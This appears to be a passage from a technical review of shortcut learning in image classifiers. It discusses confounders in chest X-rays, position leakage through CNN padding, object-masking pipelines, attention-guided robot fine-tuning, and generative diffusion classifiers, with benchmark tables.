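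All these methods require a confounder label on every training image. The benchmark tests only one confounder at a time, and none of its three confounders is a hospital. *Deep Learning Models for COVID-19 Chest X-ray Classification* applies disentanglement to the images' source by penalising a network for features that reveal which dataset an X-ray came from. In the best case, this raised AUC on unseen data by 0.13, and it worked better than blacking out everything except the lungs. Müller and Berens say it remains to be tested whether larger datasets or foundation models (large networks pretrained for many uses) reduce medical shortcuts without such measures, and they cite evidence that merging data from different hospitals can create strong correlations even in large datasets.

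### When the scanner is medical evidence

Doctors interpret an X-ray using the patient's history, and some of the cues that networks exploit reflect that history. At Mount Sinai, knowing that a portable X-ray came from a ward and not the emergency department raises the odds of pneumonia by a factor of about 1.4. A network might similarly infer from an X-ray that a patient is old and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. DeGrave told the Allen School that such a shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a doctor would not expect it and could not see it in the result. Removing these cues can make a network less accurate wherever they correlate with disease.

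Keeping them creates another problem, because the doctor often already has the same information. A doctor who orders a portable X-ray knows that the patient is too ill to move. If the doctor and the network each multiply the odds of pneumonia by 1.4 to account for this, the result is about twice the odds based on the lungs alone. One way to keep the information without counting it twice would be to train the network to judge only the lungs, then multiply its odds by those for the patient's own ward.

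Other cues are informative only because somebody has already made the diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, and these tubes are common in the NIH images labelled "pneumothorax". Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, much as the skin-lesion classifier relied on surgeons' ink marks. Because other hospitals use chest tubes too, the network could pass an external test and still miss a collapsed lung in an emergency patient who has not yet been treated.

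## Networks designed to block a shortcut

A network whose structure excluded a cue could not use it, however well the cue predicted the label, so it would not need the confounder labels that disentanglement requires. Experiments have found that ordinary convolutional networks can recover an object's location with the help of the image border, even though location looks like the easiest cue to exclude. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier expected convolution to exclude it by design.

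### How the border reveals location

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so its response to an object moves with the object. Many networks then keep only each filter's average or maximum response over all positions, which is called global pooling. If the filters worked identically everywhere, the pooled values would be the same wherever the object was.

Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that a convolutional network can use absolute position in an image. They trained a network with a single 5 × 5 filter and global max pooling to tell whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right of an image. The network classified every image correctly, even though the patch was identical in both cases.

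Designers have to decide what a filter does where the image ends. They usually centre it on every pixel in turn and fill the positions beyond the border with zeros (zero padding). If the filter is 2*k* + 1 weights wide, it applies only *a* + *k* of them to the *a*-th pixel from the border when *a* is *k* or less. A 5 × 5 filter therefore applies only 3 × 3 = 9 of its weights to a corner pixel, but all 25 to a pixel in the middle.

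Suppose the filter has one non-zero weight, which copies every pixel two places up and two places to the left. The copy of a white pixel in the bottom-right corner stays inside the image, but the copy of one in the top-left corner falls outside it. The maximum response is positive in the first case and zero in the second, so it reveals the location even after pooling.

Deep networks stack many such layers, so the effect spreads inwards from the border. When Kayhan and van Gemert added a black margin 128 pixels wide, a ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart. No pixel in a standard ImageNet image is that far from the border, since the image is 224 pixels wide and the maximum distance is 112. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches could not tell the positions apart when the object was far from the border.

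Networks trained on ordinary photographs also contain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, kept the weights of two ImageNet networks fixed and trained one small extra layer on their internal outputs to produce a map that brightened from left to right, whatever the photograph showed. The rank correlation between the layer's map and the correct one was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer received only the photograph. The layer worked at least as well on black images, so the networks did not need to infer position from the content.

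### Closing the leak

A network may encode location without using it in its answers. To test whether networks use it, Kayhan and van Gemert trained them to classify images of a red and a green block on a black background by which block was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top, and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. They swapped these positions in a second test set and compared four ways of handling the image border.

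| Border handling | Accuracy, positions as in training | Accuracy, positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrapping round to the opposite side | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution adds a wider band of zeros, so that every filter weight is applied to every pixel. It removed the shortcut entirely in this test. It lost ten points on the ordinary test because the network had not learned the order of the colours perfectly. No necessary information was missing, since the order alone determines the label. Wrapping also hides location but puts pixels from opposite sides of the image next to each other, which may explain its lower score.

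The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about networks without padding. In the table, they rely on location completely. But Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, report that a lack of padding prevents a network from encoding position. The experiments probably measure different things. Without padding, a corner pixel meets only one of the 25 weights in a 5 × 5 filter, so an object near the border can drop out of the output, and its absence gives the location away. On a uniform image, by contrast, a network without padding produces the same output everywhere, which leaves no position for an extra layer to read. (In the earlier study, removing the padding from a trained VGG16 lowered the left-to-right correlation from 0.74 to 0.38 without abolishing it.)

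Full convolution brings modest gains on photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks on part of ImageNet and shifted the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised accuracy from 82.1% to 85.7% for a ResNet-34 but only from 87.0% to 87.8% for a ResNet-101. With 50 training images for each of the 1,000 classes, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on unshifted images from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full training set it made little difference. A large training set contains objects in many positions, so a network may learn from it most of what full convolution builds in. None of these tests involves a known correlation between class and position, so they are only indirect evidence that location is a harmful shortcut in ordinary photographs.

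The design slows training only slightly, by 15% for a ResNet-50. It requires no labels for the cue and no other dataset, but the designer has to know that location is irrelevant. Kayhan and van Gemert point out that sofas appear at the bottom of photographs and sky at the top, and that a network should use location where it really distinguishes the classes. Some tasks depend on location. When Islam, Jia and Bruce trained VGG16 to mark the outlines of objects, removing the padding cut its score for overlap with the correct outlines from 23.1% to 12.3%.

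### Cutting out the object before naming it

Grass is harder to exclude than location because the pixels that show grass differ from one photograph to the next. A network has to find the cow before it can ignore the background. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) credits Aniraj and colleagues with showing in 2023 that masking the background improves out-of-distribution performance. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) makes a similar claim in its title about two-stage transformers.

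In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of this kind from networks that others had already trained. They call it OCCAM, for "object-centric classification with applied masks".

1. A segmenter, a network that divides an image into regions, outlines every object and the background without naming any of them.
2. For each region, the pipeline paints the rest of the image grey, crops the picture to the region and enlarges it to the original size.
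3. CLIP computes label probabilities for each of these cut-outs.
4. A scoring rule picks the cut-out most likely to show the main object.
5. CLIP's answer for that cut-out becomes the answer for the image.

The fourth step is the difficult one, and Rubinstein and colleagues tried two scoring rules for it. One uses five versions of CLIP and picks the cut-out on which their predictions are most certain. It measures certainty by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, which is zero when a network gives one label all the probability and highest when it spreads the probability evenly. The other picks the cut-out for which CLIP gives the correct label the highest probability, so it can be used only when that label is already known.

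The table shows results for a large CLIP network. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are worst-group accuracy. ImageNet-9 contains Xiao and colleagues' objects on random backgrounds, and the ImageNet-D images also have unusual backgrounds.

| Test | Whole image | Cut-out chosen by certainty | Cut-out chosen with the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
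| ImageNet-9 | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

The paper's headline results come from the last column, which overstates what the pipeline could do in practice. On a task with two labels, the rule succeeds whenever CLIP labels at least one cut-out correctly. If an image had five cut-outs and CLIP guessed at random on each, the rule would still succeed 97% of the time (1 − 1/2<sup>5</sup>). Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could actually use the rule, and offer it as a measure of how good the cut-outs are. They report that, with their segmenter, its results are very close to those from classifying the true foreground object. Even so, the perfect score on UrbanCars is weak evidence that the shortcut is gone.

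Choosing by certainty is a fair test, with mixed results. The gain is large on ImageNet-D, moderate on UrbanCars and small on Waterbirds, and on ImageNet-9 the pipeline does worse than CLIP alone. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two rules separated objects from backgrounds almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.896 and 0.901. Certainty may work less well on the other tests because the shortcut can influence which cut-out is chosen. If CLIP associates water with waterbirds, its certainty may be higher for a patch of sea than for the landbird in front of it.

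Rubinstein and colleagues also tried leaving the background visible and giving the network the mask as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue. They used AlphaCLIP, a variant of CLIP that accepts such a channel. When they used the correct label to choose the mask on Waterbirds, this method scored 89.1%, less than the 96.0% they got by replacing the background with grey.

Rubinstein and colleagues then used the pipeline to examine CounterAnimals, a benchmark with two sets of photographs of the same 45 kinds of animal, one with common backgrounds (polar bears on snow) and one with rarer ones (polar bears on dirt). CLIP was 15.0 percentage points less accurate on the second set. With the background painted out, the gap was still 8.8 points, or 8.5 when they used the correct label to choose the cut-out. They conclude that the photographs with rare backgrounds are probably harder for other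 reasons as well, so the original gap exaggerates the effect of the background. Some of the remaining gap could come from imperfect masks.

### What the segmenter brings with it

The segmenter was trained on 151,000 images in which the objects had been outlined. Adding it to a classifier therefore brings in information from those images about where objects begin and end. This makes the pipeline partly a dataset fix, although the classifier's own training images are unchanged.

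FT-Dinosaur learns to divide an image into objects without outlines, by reconstructing the features of a self-supervised network, so comparing it with the trained segmenter gives an idea of how much the outlines matter. With the cut-out chosen by certainty, FT-Dinosaur raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only from 83.6% to 83.8% and lowered accuracy on ImageNet-9 from 91.9% to 84.0%. The trained segmenter did better on both, at 86.8% and 88.6%, and the two were equal on UrbanCars. The methods also differ in architecture, so the outlines may not account for the whole difference.

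The pipeline also relies on the assumption that labels refer to objects, so it classifies the bird even when bird and background always match. It needs no group labels or examples of birds on the wrong background, but it would fail at recognising habitats.

Cutting out the object also leaves every cue inside the outline, including the elephant's skin and traces of the camera. Networks could often identify the hospital from the centre of Compton and colleagues' X-rays, so even a perfect outline of the lungs would not remove that cue. The method also needs more computation, because the classifier has to process every cut-out instead of one image, and choosing by certainty takes five classifiers.

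### Training a robot where to look

Sun and colleagues applied the same idea to large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually fine-tune such a network on recorded demonstrations of a task, and it may then rely on unrelated objects that were on the table during the recordings. They named their system after the fovea, the small part of the retina that sees fine detail.

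The name suggests a new kind of eye, but the robot's network keeps its original structure. A separate, smaller network learns from masks that people have annotated to mark the robot and the objects that matter for a given instruction. During fine-tuning, its masks serve as targets for the main network's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each patch of the image influences the computation. The loss is

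action loss + λ‖*a* − *w*‖²,

where *a* lists the share of attention that each patch receives, *w* lists the share of the mask in each patch, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Sun and colleagues found that the two terms often pulled the weights in opposite directions. Whenever they did, the training algorithm removed the part of the attention gradient that worked against the action gradient. This happened in 11,152 of 20,000 steps, and without the correction training became unstable.

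After fine-tuning, the mask network is no longer needed, and the robot sees the whole scene. By this report's definitions, the method is an objective fix that depends on extra labels. It does not block any cue, because the network's input still includes irrelevant objects on the table.

Sun and colleagues tested four networks on eight simulated tasks, such as making coffee, with and without three to five irrelevant objects in the scene. They also tested one of the four, π<sub>0.5</sub>, on five tasks using a real robot arm, with 30 attempts per task in each setting. The table gives the average success rate of π<sub>0.5</sub> across tasks.

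| Fine-tuning | Simulation, as in training | Simulation, added objects | Real robot, as in training | Real robot, changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83% | 41% | 60% | 27% |
| With attention loss | 88% | 71% | 69% | 53% |

The other three networks improved in the same way in the simulation. These success rates are better evidence than the paper's measurements of attention. Overlap between the network's attention and human masks rose from 0.17 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the new loss rewards that overlap, and attention does not always show which parts of an image determine the output.

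The attention loss also improved performance in the original scenes, so there is no sign of a trade-off with ordinary accuracy. Its main drawback is the annotation it requires. A person marks the objects in one or a few frames and a labelling tool carries the mask through the rest of the video, but somebody still has to decide what matters for each task. Sun and colleagues warn that the masks may be wrong when objects are hidden or when it is unclear what is relevant. They compared their method with standard fine-tuning, but not with training on demonstrations that already include random objects, which would be the obvious way to fix the problem in the data.

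### Simpler rules and early vision

Some designs build in a general preference instead of targeting one cue. Shrestha and colleagues' OccamNets (2022) favour simpler hypotheses. This should help when the intended feature is simpler than the shortcut, as it may be when a network combines the object with irrelevant details of the scene, but it could do harm when the shortcut is simpler. In Shah and colleagues' images, for example, a stronger preference for simplicity would not make a network use the vehicle instead of the simpler digit.

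Malhotra and colleagues proposed in 2020 to give networks a front end modelled on early vision. A stage that passes on roughly what people perceive could weaken cues that people cannot see, such as faint pixel patterns, but it would not weaken visible cues, such as the grass around a cow. Resembling biological vision also does not guarantee that a network will prefer shape. Hermann and colleagues tested networks modelled on the primate visual system and found shape biases similar to those of ordinary convolutional networks.

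### Modelling the whole image

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the image, *p*(*y* | *x*), so it can stop learning once a few cues are enough to predict the label. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained networks to do the reverse. A generative classifier learns *p*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the image given each label, and chooses

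the label *y* with the largest *p*(*x* | *y*) *p*(*y*),

where *p*(*y*) is how common the label is. By Bayes' rule, this is also the label with the highest probability given the image. To learn *p*(*x* | *y*), the network has to account for everything in the picture, including the cow as well as the grass.

For images, Li and colleagues used diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. Such a network learns to remove noise from pictures of a given class. To classify a photograph, the method

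1. adds random noise to the photograph;
2. asks the network to predict that noise, once on the assumption that the photograph shows a waterbird and once on the assumption that it shows a landbird;
3. repeats this with 100 different samples of noise and averages the squared errors;
4. chooses the label with the lower average error.

A classifier that models the grass can still use it to identify cows. In the earlier example with cows and grass, where the shape detector is less reliable than the grass, a perfect generative classifier would give the same answers as the best ordinary classifier. Any advantage of the generative classifier has to come from what it learns from limited data when the intended feature is enough, or nearly enough, to predict the label.

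Li and colleagues studied such a case with a task much like Puli and colleagues' linear one. The intended feature is +1 or −1 depending on the label, plus random variation with standard deviation σ = 0.15. The shortcut is +*B* or −*B* and matches the label 90% of the time. More than 1,000 other inputs are noise. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, the ordinary approach, with linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method that fits a bell curve to each class. The generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it heavily until it had thousands.

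The formula for discriminant analysis shows why. With plenty of data, it weights each of these features by the difference between the two class averages, divided by the variance within a class. For the intended feature, this is 2/0.15², or about 89. For the shortcut, the class averages are 0.8*B* and −0.8*B* and the variance is 0.36*B*², so the weight is about 4.4/*B*. The shortcut's value is *B*, so its size cancels out, unlike in max-margin training, and it contributes about 4.4 to the score, compared with about 89 for the intended feature.

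The same formula predicts when the method fails. If σ is 0.6, the intended feature contributes only about 5.6, while the shortcut still contributes 4.4. In that case, Li and colleagues found that discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary data and the exceptions. They conclude that generative classifiers rely more on features that agree consistently with the label, and that neither approach is always better.

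### Results on five benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared the approaches on four image tasks and one text task. The image tasks were Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon17 and FMoW. In Camelyon17, the training slides of cells come from three hospitals and the test slides from a fourth. FMoW has satellite images from different regions and periods. The text task, CivilComments, is to recognise toxic comments. The earlier methods in the table include Just Train Twice and sampling each class equally often. "Shifted" means worst-group accuracy, except on Camelyon17, where it means accuracy at the fourth hospital.

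| Task | Standard training, ordinary | Standard training, shifted | Best earlier method, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

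The generative classifier did best on every shifted test, without being given any information about the shortcuts. Li and colleagues chose all settings by accuracy on ordinary validation data, as a developer without group labels would have to. But the classifier's advantage varies widely. On CelebA, it is only half a point over an ordinary network trained with blond and non-blond people sampled equally often, and on CivilComments it comes with an 11-point loss in accuracy on ordinary test data.

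The Waterbirds result looks more impressive than it is, because the competing networks were trained from scratch. With ImageNet pretraining and a small balanced set of images, retraining the last layer reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy. The generative classifier also relied partly on pretraining, since the network that compresses its input images had been trained on other data. When Li and colleagues replaced that network with a simple method fitted only to the Waterbirds images, worst-group accuracy fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still almost twice the figure for standard training. On Camelyon17, the same replacement raised accuracy at the fourth hospital from 90.8% to 93.8%, so the pretrained network does not generally explain the gains.

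The image experiments change the network as well as the objective. The diffusion model has 395 million weights, while a ResNet-50 has 26 million, and the two have very different structures. Larger ResNets did not do better on Waterbirds, so size alone is an unlikely explanation, but structure might contribute.

On the text task, Li and colleagues trained the same transformer on the same comments with three objectives. Worst-group accuracy was 35.7% when the network predicted the label from the text, and 35.4% when it also had to predict the text without knowing the label. It rose to 61.4% when the network predicted the text from the label. The improvement therefore came from the objective, not from the architecture or the data. Learning to model the text helped only when the network also used that model to choose the label.

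Measurements during training on the text task support the explanation that ordinary classifiers stop learning too early. The ordinary classifier's gradient from the comments that fit the shortcut soon fell almost to zero, leaving little to push the network towards the intended feature. The generative classifier's gradients from both kinds of comment stayed about the same size throughout.

Training an image model of this kind takes about three days on one graphics processor. Using it is the greater computational burden, because classifying each Waterbirds photograph takes 200 runs of the large network, compared with one run for a ResNet, and the number grows with the number of labels. Li and colleagues call the amount of computation "impractically high" at present. They also do not know how to combine the method with complex augmentations such as Mixup, which blends training images, so developers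 who adopt it may have to give up some of the dataset fixes that work for ordinary classifiers.
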